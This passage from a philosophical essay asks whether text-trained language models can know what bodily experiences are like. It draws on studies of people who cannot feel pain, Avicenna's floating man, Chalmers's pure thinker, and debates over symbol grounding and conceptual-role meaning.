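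Like Ana with the fruit, a childless woman has a related experience to start from, such as love for her sister. As far as anyone knows, a text-trained model has no such experience, so Kind's argument supports the case for prospective parents much more strongly than it supports the second-hand embodiment argument.

Paul also helped develop a test for transformation that applies to machines. In *When New Experience Leads to New Knowledge*, Ongchoco, Davis and colleagues (2024) propose looking at how an agent learns after its surroundings change. The new experience was epistemically transformative if the agent has to learn almost from scratch, but only extended what it knew if its earlier knowledge helps. They illustrate this with an artificial agent that learns to navigate a flat world and then moves to either a larger flat world or a three-dimensional one.

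Researchers could use such a test to measure how well text prepares a model for a camera or a robot's body, but it would be risky to treat the result as a measure of knowing what something is like. The language models that learned to control simulated bodies had a head start, but models trained on random symbols had at least as big a head start. After years of studying colour, Mary might also learn to sort tomatoes by ripeness much faster than a small child does, even though she had never seen red before.

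## People who have never felt pain judging the pain of others

People with congenital insensitivity to pain have never felt a toothache, a burn or a broken bone. Human Disease Genes' *Clinical characteristics* describes one genetic form in which people have normal intelligence and can feel touch, pressure, warmth and tickling. As small children they bite their own lips, tongues and fingers, because it doesn't hurt, and burns and fractures are common.

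People who have never felt pain are the real counterparts of Pain-Mary. Paul's would-be parent wants to know what having a child would be like because she is deciding about her own life. But many decisions about pain concern someone else's pain, such as whether a patient needs a stronger drug or whether a joke has gone too far. If making these decisions well requires acquaintance with pain, we should expect people who have never felt any to misjudge how much others are suffering, or to care less about it.

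Cognition and Culture's *Is resonance the cement of society?* explains the psychological theory of embodied simulation, which holds that people understand one another's feelings by automatically re-creating them. Brain-imaging studies give the theory some support, because similar regions become active when people feel an emotion and when they see it in others. If the theory is right, someone who has never felt pain could not understand another person's pain in this way, because she would have no pain of her own to re-create.

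### Mosquito bites and missed dives

In *Is pain the price of empathy?*, Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006) compared patients who had never felt pain with people who felt it normally. According to The Neurocritic's *Misery and Empathy* (2006), the researchers first pricked, pinched and pressed the twelve patients' limbs and faces and applied temperatures of 0 and 50 degrees Celsius. None of the patients grimaced, pulled away or showed any discomfort.

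The participants then rated how much various situations would hurt, from 1 to 10, for themselves and other people. The situations, all described in words, included a mosquito bite and a visit to a dentist who drills without a painkiller. The patients' ratings for other people did not differ from the control group's. The patients were also about as ready as the control group to see pain in people's faces.

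The results were different for video clips of accidents, which came from the website Stupidvideos.com. A skateboarder landed on his back, a woman fell forward on a treadmill, and a gymnast came off the horizontal bar. The clips didn't include the victims' faces or any cries of pain. The patients rated these accidents as less painful than the control group did, varied more in their ratings, and had weaker emotional reactions.

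A likely reason is that the patients had often heard people say how much dentists and mosquito bites hurt, but nobody had told them about this gymnast. A viewer who feels pain can wince at his landing, while a patient has to work out how much it hurts from the height of the bar and the part of his body that hits the floor.

Another possible reason is that the patients have had falls of their own that didn't hurt. A patient who judged the gymnast by his own experience would guess too low, so the patients might be misled by the experience they have, as well as limited by the experience they lack. A text-trained model has had no painless falls to mislead it. The patients may also have been right. Danziger and colleagues compared their ratings with other viewers' ratings, not with the gymnast's own, and viewers who wince may overestimate the pain.

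Both groups also filled in a questionnaire that measures how strongly people tend to feel what others are feeling, and their scores were similar. Patients with higher scores gave higher pain ratings to both the faces and the accidents, but there was no such connection in the control group. Danziger and colleagues conclude that patients may greatly underestimate other people's pain when there are few emotional cues, unless they have enough empathy to make up for their own insensitivity to pain.

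Twelve people is a very small sample for a result like this. If the correlation among them were 0.7, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.9. With so few patients, a modest difference could also go undetected on the tasks where they seemed normal.

### Thirteen patients in a scanner

In 2009, Nicolas Danziger, Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron scanned the brains of 13 patients who had never felt pain and 13 other people. The participants saw body parts in painful situations and faces in pain, and had to imagine how the person felt. The patients' responses were normal in the anterior insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, two regions that are active both when people are in pain and when they see others in pain. ShockMD's *The Neurobiology of Empathy through Pain Research* (2009) quotes the researchers' earlier prediction that the patients would show less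 activity there.

The researchers concluded that these regions may respond to how upsetting a sight is, rather than re-create the pain. Jarrett (2009), in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain*, adds that the same regions are active in grief and social exclusion, so the patients may have drawn on those feelings. A woman who has lost a parent knows something about suffering, even if she has never felt physical pain. In Cath's terms, she might have silver-standard knowledge of other people's pain, though of rather poor quality, because grief is not much like the pain of a crushed finger.

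In the control group, more activity in these regions went with more bodily arousal, which suggests that the sight affected them physically. The patients showed no such link, but the more empathic patients had more activity in regions along the middle of the brain that people use to take someone else's perspective. This fits the idea that the patients were working out how the other person must feel, but the researchers had told them to do so. The study therefore shows that patients can take this perspective when asked, but not that they do it whenever they see an accident.

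### Hypnotising a healthy hand

Braboszcz, Brandao-Farinelli and Vuilleumier (2017), in *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others*, reduced pain in people who normally feel it. They recruited 20 people who were easy to hypnotise and analysed the results of 17. An anaesthetist suggested that the participants' right hand had become a statue's hand and that they were wrapping it in layers of bandage. Under hypnosis, participants could bear temperatures about 1.3 degrees higher before reporting pain.

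The participants looked at photographs of hands either holding a scalpel or being cut by one. Their only task was to press a button when they saw a left hand. When they were in their normal state, the painful photographs produced more activity than the harmless ones in the anterior insula, the amygdala and several other regions that respond to pain. Braboszcz and colleagues found no significant difference in those regions when the participants were under hypnosis. The hypnotized participants still responded strongly to occasional pictures of other body parts, so they weren't simply drowsy. Several said afterwards that the painful photographs had upset them less under hypnosis.

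Braboszcz and colleagues cite an experiment in which a placebo painkiller reduced brain responses to both felt and observed pain. But another study, which compared finer patterns of brain activity, found that observed pain had more to do with perspective-taking than with feeling pain. Braboszcz and colleagues suspect that the second study's instructions explain the difference, because participants in that study had to imagine the injury happening to them or judge whether someone was suffering.

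The hypnosis result is hard to reconcile with the 2009 study, because people whose pain was temporarily reduced responded less to other people's pain, while people who had never felt pain responded normally. Braboszcz and colleagues suggest that the patients reach the same response by a more deliberate process. They have had a lifetime to develop one, whereas the hypnotised participants had about a quarter of an hour to get used to a numb hand. The tasks also differed, and looking for left hands gives people little reason to think about how anyone feels.

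Even if the hypnosis result is right, it is weak evidence about acquaintance. Hypnosis made the participants less sensitive to pain, but they had presumably been cut and burned before, and nothing suggests that they forgot what it was like. Braboszcz and colleagues also didn't collect ratings of the pain in the photographs, so the participants might have judged it as accurately as ever. And because the experiment didn't include other kinds of upsetting picture for comparison, hypnosis may have made them calmer about unpleasant sights in general.

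### Does concern depend on having suffered?

In Andrew Miller's novel *Ingenious Pain*, a man who has never been able to feel pain becomes a skilled but unfeeling surgeon. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer thought their results were evidence against this portrayal, and the patients' ordinary empathy scores support that view. But the scores come from a questionnaire, and people may describe themselves as kinder than they are. Neither study recorded what the patients did when someone near them was hurt.

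Having felt pain doesn't guarantee concern for others who are in pain. Psychopaths have presumably felt pain, but *The social and personality neuroscience of empathy for pain and touch* reports that they lack the usual emotional reactions and sympathy, even though they are at least as good as most people at working out what others think and feel. A weak reaction in the brain doesn't imply indifference either. Lamm, Meltzoff and Decety (2009) describe an experiment in which doctors who practise acupuncture saw needles pricking people's bodies. The regions that respond to pain became active in other viewers but not in the doctors, and it would be unfair to conclude from this that the doctors didn't care about their patients.

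Insensitivity to pain has a much clearer effect on how people look after themselves. Gerrans (2024), in *Pain suffering and the self*, points out that images of injury can distress these patients, yet they lack the usual motivation to avoid injury themselves. He quotes a report of a woman who often smelled her own burning flesh before she noticed that anything was wrong. She seems to have understood that burns are bad, but had no pain to warn her that she was being burned. Other people snatch a hand off a hot stove because it hurts, not because they remember what burns are like.

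### Seeing why pain is bad

According to Mørch's *Phenomenal Knowledge Why*, Guy Kahane argued in 2010 that someone who feels pain for the first time learns why it is bad and why we shouldn't inflict it on others. Mørch makes a related claim about why people avoid pain. She imagines a Mary with congenital insensitivity to pain who discovers a cure, takes it and then burns her hand. Mary now knows what pain is like, and thinks she finally understands why people try to avoid it.

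Mary already had a complete physical explanation of why people avoid pain, but such explanations end in laws of physics that nobody can explain further. Mørch thinks that "because it feels like *this*" needs no further explanation. In another of her examples, Maya has never felt pain and doesn't know that people avoid it. When she steps on a nail, she can predict at once, from this one experience, that everyone else will also try to avoid the feeling unless they have a reason to put up with it.

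If Kahane is right, a person who has never suffered can know that pain is bad, because everyone says so, but can't fully understand why. She is like someone who gives up meat because a friend says eating it is wrong. It is less clear that she would treat people any worse. A midwife who has never given birth can tell from a patient's face and words that the patient needs pain relief. To act well, the midwife has to know how bad the pain is and what will help, and she can learn both without having been in labour. She can also see how much people will give up to make pain stop, which is good evidence of how much it matters.

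This reply is convincing when there are cues, but the accident clips are a problem for it, because the patients had no facial expression or report to go by. Suppose a mother who can't feel pain sees her son fall off a swing. If he screams, she can probably judge how badly he is hurt as well as anyone. If he gets up without a sound, she is more likely than other parents to think he is fine, however much she loves him.

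Pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain damage, also poses a difficulty for Kahane's side. Gerrans describes people with the condition who say they feel pain but don't mind it. If they are right, people must learn why pain is bad from its unpleasantness, and other experiences are unpleasant too. People with congenital insensitivity to pain may therefore have learned much the same thing from grief.

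In *Knowledge by Acquaintance & Impartial Virtue*, Atiq connects indifference with ignorance more directly. Atiq argues that if you were acquainted with another person's pain and their aversion to it, you would feel that aversion too and want the pain to stop. Callous people lack this knowledge, but Atiq admits that everyone else does too, because nobody feels anyone else's pain. Kind people have their own distress, which is an imperfect substitute, and the courage not to look away.

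One objection is that people who help in order to end their own distress are being selfish. Atiq replies that a person can want *this pain* to stop, and not because it is hers, which seems fair. But his account puts people who can't feel pain much closer to everyone else than one might expect. When the gymnast falls, neither people who can't feel pain nor viewers who wince are acquainted with his pain. The viewers who wince have a better substitute, but distress from some other kind of suffering could also make a person want to help.

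### What the patients have and a model lacks

The two studies of patients included at most 25 people, and some may have taken part in both. These people are also familiar with suffering. The encyclopaedia article *Congenital insensitivity to pain* mentions a 2019 argument that they may even feel some forms of pain that don't come from the nerves that detect injury. They have also lived with people who feel pain. A boy with the condition can watch his sister shut her fingers in a door, hear her cry out, and ask her about it afterwards.

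A text-trained model has neither advantage, since it has never seen a face and, as far as anyone knows, has never felt anything unpleasant. The patients' concern for others is therefore no evidence that a model would care about anyone. Their good judgement is more relevant, at least for situations described in words, because a model can learn from text how much people say a dentist's drill hurts. Its developers can also train it to respond helpfully to reports of pain, whether or not it cares.

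The patients' results suggest that a language model will have more trouble judging the pain of people who don't complain. A cyclist might write only that he went over the handlebars and is going to bed early. The model can't see that he is pale, but it has processed many accounts of similar crashes. It can also ask him whether his head hurts, which the patients watching the gymnast couldn't do.

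## A thinker with no senses

The patients who had never felt pain could still see, hear and grieve. In the eleventh century, the Persian philosopher Avicenna imagined a man who senses nothing. The man comes into existence fully grown, floating in the air or in empty space, with his eyes covered and his limbs spread so that they don't touch one another. He can't feel even a breeze. Avicenna had no doubt that this man would affirm that he existed, although he would know nothing of his limbs or of anything outside him.

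On a common reading, Avicenna wanted to show that the self is distinct from the body. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, uses the floating man to ask whether a mind needs senses. He challenges the *sense-thought thesis*, which says that nothing can think unless it can sense or once could. Many philosophers have accepted this for human beings. Thomas Aquinas held that nothing gets into the intellect except through the senses, but he made an exception for angels. Chalmers focuses on the version without exceptions because critics of language models often rely on it to argue that these models don't think, since they have no senses.

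### From the floating man to the pure thinker

The floating man could see if someone uncovered his eyes, and he may be able to feel his heartbeat or picture things. Chalmers defines a *pure thinker* as one that has never been able to sense anything and can't form sensory images. He defines sensing broadly, to include the bodily senses and any input from outside, but not introspection.

No human has ever been a pure thinker, as far as Chalmers knows. Helen Keller was deaf and blind, but not from birth, and she could touch, taste and smell. Chalmers thinks a baby with no senses would very probably never learn to think. So he is asking what is possible for any thinker, including a machine.

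Imagine an AI system that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two, and it proves that there are infinitely many primes. To do this, it takes any finite list of primes, multiplies them and adds 1. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so the result has a prime factor not on the list. The proof doesn't seem to depend on what anything looks or sounds like.

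Chalmers's argument then goes as follows:

1. A thinker without senses seems conceivable.
2. Whatever seems conceivable is possible, unless there is a *defeater*, which is a particular reason to think that appearances are misleading.
3. There is no good defeater in this case.
4. So a thinker without senses is possible.

Someone in 1700 could have imagined water without hydrogen, but chemists later discovered that water is H₂O, so what he imagined was impossible. That discovery is an example of a defeater. Scientists might likewise discover that thinking depends on the senses in some hidden way, which would make a thinker with no senses impossible.

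*Strong concept empiricism* would be a reason to expect this. It holds that every concept consists partly of sensory experience or sensory representation. That is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two". The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou and the philosopher Jesse Prinz have defended it for human beings, but Chalmers thinks the evidence shows that people use both sensory and non-sensory representations. Even Barsalou allows that an AI system might have concepts with no sensory basis.

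According to the *strong embodied-mind thesis*, all thinking consists partly of processes that involve the body. A related thesis is that all thinking consists partly of processes that involve bodily movement. Chalmers replies that proving a theorem may require mental action, but that it is hard to see why a thinker would need to be able to move a limb to do it. He responds similarly to the claim that all thought depends on the thinker's surroundings. Burge and Putnam made a good case that thoughts about arthritis and water can depend on those surroundings, but their examples don't show that a solitary thinker couldn't think that two plus two is four.

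Chalmers admits that these replies are quick and far from conclusive. The first step may be the weakest. When people imagine someone proving a theorem, they tend to imagine a voice in her head or symbols on a page, which are both sensory images. Chalmers asks us to take the images away, but it is difficult to tell just by imagining whether any thought would be left. His fallback is that if human thinking turned out to have a hidden ingredient, a machine that met every other requirement would be doing something very similar, which he calls "schminking" and would put on a par with thinking.

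### From arithmetic to Obama

The philosopher Catherine Wilson thinks that little would be left of a mind that outlived its body, and that it would be "numb and inert". Chalmers agrees that being a pure thinker would not be much fun, but thinks it could have a wide range of thoughts. It could think that it exists, that one thing causes another, and that something other than itself is causing its thoughts. If it could introspect, it might develop a small science of its own thinking.

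Unlike a pure thinker, a language model takes in and produces text. Chalmers therefore describes a second being, the *pure thinker/talker*, which can also understand and produce language but has no other senses. It receives words directly, without seeing or hearing them. Chalmers doesn't claim that language models are thinker/talkers, since that would require showing that they think.

| Subject | Pure thinker | Thinker/talker |
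|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic | Yes | Yes |
| Itself and its own thoughts | Yes | Yes |
| Causes and laws | Yes | Yes |
| Barack Obama, water | Only as whatever fits a description | Yes, through other people's use of the words |
| Space | Perhaps only its mathematical structure | Perhaps only its mathematical structure |
| "Red", "painful", "loud" | Only in part, through structure | Only in part, through structure and deference to other speakers |
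| "Walking", "dancing" | Only in part | Only in part |

Language makes the biggest difference to thoughts about particular things. If someone tells the thinker/talker that Obama comes from Hawaii and was president of the United States, it can then think about Obama himself, as people do when they read about someone in a newspaper. It can't point at a stranger and think "that person", but if a speaker says "That person is hungry", it can think about the same person by relying on the speaker.

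Chalmers calls pure thinkers "largely structuralist thinkers", at least about everything outside the mind. They have concepts from logic, mathematics and metaphysics, and a few others such as *cause* and *truth*. They can suppose that certain quantities obey certain laws, but they can't know what the quantities are like. If such a thought meant only that *some* relation holds among the quantities, Newman's proof would make it almost trivial. It means more if the thinker understands what a law or a cause is. Russell would have required acquaintance with causation for this understanding, whereas Chalmers thinks that a structural concept can get its content largely from its role in the thinker's reasoning.

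Even if Chalmers is right about all of this, his view does little to support the second-hand embodiment argument. Although he credits minds without senses with a great deal of understanding, the words he thinks a thinker/talker would only partly understand are the ones that describe bodily life.

### Could Mary answer anything new?

A partial understanding of "red" may not matter much if the thinker can do everything else just as well. Chalmers considers an ideal version of Mary, who has complete physical knowledge and reasons perfectly. When she leaves her room, she gains an experience and a concept. But he doubts she could then answer any question she couldn't have answered before, though she might answer some questions faster.

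There is good reason to agree with him. Mary knows how the brains and fingers of people with colour vision work, so she could calculate, letter by letter, what one of them would type in reply to any question, and then type the same thing. This would work even on Jackson's early view, in which the felt qualities of experience have no physical effects.

However, the argument covers only questions that Mary could already understand. After her release, she can ask whether *R*, the concept she formed by looking at something red, picks out the quality that tomatoes produce in other people, and she can answer that it does. On Chalmers's own account of *R*, she could not have had this thought in her room. She would have learned something, even though an examiner would notice no difference in her written answers.

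Real people also can't calculate what somebody's fingers will do. When asked whether a mustard tie would look good with a lilac shirt, most people picture the two together. Chalmers accepts that an ordinary Mary might find some questions about colour easier once she had seen it. Similarly, the patients who had never felt pain might have judged the gymnast's fall differently if they had felt it.

Chalmers makes a similar claim about machines. GPT-4 came in a text-only version and one that also handled images, and in 2023 the two did about equally well on law exams and other standard tests. Later comparisons of other such pairs also found only small gains from pictures. Chalmers argues that in a powerful enough model, pictures should give no advantage on questions asked in words, provided that the text-only model gets the same information, which would require someone to describe everything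 in the pictures for it.

Spelling out everything a person sees would take a long time. A colour photograph a thousand dots wide and a thousand dots high consists of three million numbers, one each for the red, green and blue light at every dot. A typist who entered one number a second without stopping would need about five weeks. People instead write "gorgeous sunset over the harbour", which leaves out most of what they saw.

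Chalmers may well be right about what would happen if the information were equal, but with ordinary text it isn't. Typing out the numbers would not help the second-hand embodiment argument either, because they come from a camera, not a person describing what she saw.

The typed-out photograph also raises a puzzle that Chalmers leaves open. A computer stores an image as a string of numbers. If a text-only model could process the same numbers as well as a model with a camera, it is unclear why only the model with a camera should have sensory experiences. Perhaps neither has any, or perhaps the numbers play a different role in each. Chalmers tentatively suggests instead that processing written-out images so well might be a sort of sensing. Even then, the model would be sensing by processing an image it had been given rather than by reading about one.

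### Dictionaries and definitions

Chalmers's opponents think that a system without senses has a problem with nearly all its words, not just "red". In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad described the problem as how symbols could mean something to the system itself, not only to the people who interpret them. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish this from John Searle's Chinese Room of 1980, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Searle meant his argument to apply to neural networks too, whereas Harnad aimed his only at programs that manipulate symbols. Harnad hoped to solve the problem by combining such programs with neural networks.

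Harnad is much less hopeful about language models. *Language Writ Large* (Harnad, 2024), a published conversation with GPT-4, describes how he and his colleagues studied dictionaries as networks, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it defines. They looked for the smallest set of words from which a reader could learn all the others by definition alone. Such a set contains only about 1,000 words, and many different sets of that size would work.

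A reader who knows what "round", "red" and "fruit" mean can learn the word "apple" from the definition "a round, red fruit". But she can't have learned every word from definitions. Harnad thinks she must have learned some by seeing and handling things and learning from her mistakes. A language model has learned no words that way, so he concludes that none of its words are grounded. On his view, it can explain a new word to a person, as a dictionary can, without understanding the word itself.

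The study of dictionaries supports the claim that definitions need a starting point, but it doesn't show that this has to be sensory. Harnad himself exempts words such as "if", which he says are used in sentences but don't refer to anything. Chalmers would add "two", "cause" and "I" to the words a thinker could understand without senses. They disagree about whether a system with only these words would understand a little or nothing, but neither thinks it could build a full understanding of "red" from them.

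### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as a relation *M* between a set *E* of expressions and a set *I* of communicative intents, the things that speakers use expressions to get across:

*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*.

Understanding an expression means working out the speaker's intent from it. When someone says "Open the window!", her intent concerns a window, which is outside language. Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on text receives expressions but never intents, so it can't learn how they pair up.

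Bender and Koller use a thought experiment to show what they expect to go wrong. An octopus listens in on two islanders through an undersea cable, then cuts the cable and starts replying in place of one of them. It manages small talk well enough. Then the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how well it works. The octopus has no idea what coconuts or ropes are, so it answers "Cool idea, great job!", which has often been a suitable reply. Finally, a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, but the octopus can't help.

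When Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2 in 2019, the model produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller also argued that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies, because people keep finding new things to say. That was a mistake, since language models regularly give good answers to messages that nobody has sent before.

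But chatbots have learned from more than plain text, and Bender and Koller never claimed that their argument covered systems with extra training data. They also say that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects. A text-only model couldn't either, because it can't see the row. It therefore can't apply the word by sight, but neither can a person blind from birth, and she knows what "coconut" means.

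Bender and Koller add that children don't learn a language just by hearing it. Dutch children who chose to watch German television, for example, didn't learn German from it. Television gave them pictures as well as sound, but no one to talk to. Language models learned German without anyone to talk to either, so how children learn may be a poor guide to what a machine needs.

### Knives, umbrellas and the missing context

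In *Word meaning in minds and machines*, Lake and Murphy (2020) ask whether language models are good theories of how people understand words. Someone who understands "knife" can say that the one on the table is dirty, fetch another when asked, or ask for a butter knife because she wants one. She also understands why someone without a knife might open a parcel with keys. Lake and Murphy argue that a text-only model connects "knife" only to other words, such as "blade" and "sharp", and that word meaning has to be grounded in perception and action.

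Lake and Murphy's tests of language models are long out of date, but one of their experiments with pictures is still instructive. They showed photographs of animals sheltering from the rain under leaves and flowers to image-recognition systems that could identify ordinary umbrellas. The systems mostly failed to recognize anything like an umbrella. They had learned what umbrellas look like but not what umbrellas are for, and people write a great deal about what things are for. Lake and Murphy accept that knowledge drawn from text might acquire real content once it was connected to systems for perception and movement. On that view, text could supply much, but not all, of a word's meaning.

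In *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, Durt, Froese and Fuchs agree with Ludwig Wittgenstein that a word's meaning usually depends on how people use it, but they point out that text records only part of this use. A transcript may contain the words "not that one, the other one" without any mention of the two jars the speaker was choosing between. They think language models still write well because human language is full of repeated patterns and readers supply the missing context.

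Researchers gave GPT-3 a survey question about strange experiences during the Covid pandemic. It replied that it had been feeling more anxious and having intrusive thoughts about the virus. The researchers compare such writing to an empty glove that moves as if a hand were inside.

This is a good reason not to treat a model's talk of feelings as evidence that it has feelings. It is less convincing as a general account of what models do, since they have found new mathematical proofs.

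### Postage stamps

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, deny that words generally get their meaning from the things they refer to. Most people can picture a postage stamp, but a country could have stamps that are made of glass or too small to see, and intelligent ants might use a scent. Nobody has considered all these possibilities, yet people know what "stamp" means. Piantadosi and Hill think this is because people know the *conceptual role* of a stamp, the way the concept relates to other concepts. Roughly, a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that the letter will be delivered.

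In physics, the equation *F* = *ma* relates force to mass and acceleration. Few people can say what force ultimately is, but their thoughts about the equation aren't meaningless. Piantadosi and Hill argue that a model can learn such relations from text because the people who wrote it were using them, much as a scientist can work out how gravity behaves from the motion of the moon. They also treat reference and appearance as parts of a concept's role that matter for some words, and they grant that the octopus doesn't know what coconuts look like.

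Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, raise several problems for this view. If a word's meaning depends on all its connections, any new fact about letters could change the meaning of "stamp" and of every word connected to it. It is also unclear whether the statistical patterns in a model amount to the kind of reasoning that conceptual roles require. Ned Block, who developed an influential version of the theory, held that a concept's role has to connect sensory inputs with behaviour, and a language model has neither in any straightforward sense.

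Millière and Buckner describe a study that bears on the problem about reasoning. It found a procedure inside language models for solving syllogisms on any subject, though the models' knowledge of the world could override it when a conclusion was hard to believe. People make similar mistakes, so these errors don't show that the models weren't reasoning. The study suggests that the models have at least some of the logical concepts that Chalmers's thinkers would need.

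*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the specialists in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Millière and Buckner think much of the disagreement comes from the theories of meaning that people start with. Someone who thinks a word's history fixes what it refers to can accept that a model's words refer to things even though the model has no senses, while someone who thinks meaning requires direct contact with the world will deny it, even if both have seen the same experiments.

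Conceptual role is most convincing as an account of meaning for words like "stamp", because a stamp could look like anything and still be a stamp. It is less convincing for "pain". Suppose some state always followed an injury and made people pull away and call a doctor, but felt like a warm bath. Most people would say it wasn't pain. A thinker with no senses could learn to say so too, because people often write that what matters about pain is how it feels, but it still wouldn't know how pain feels.
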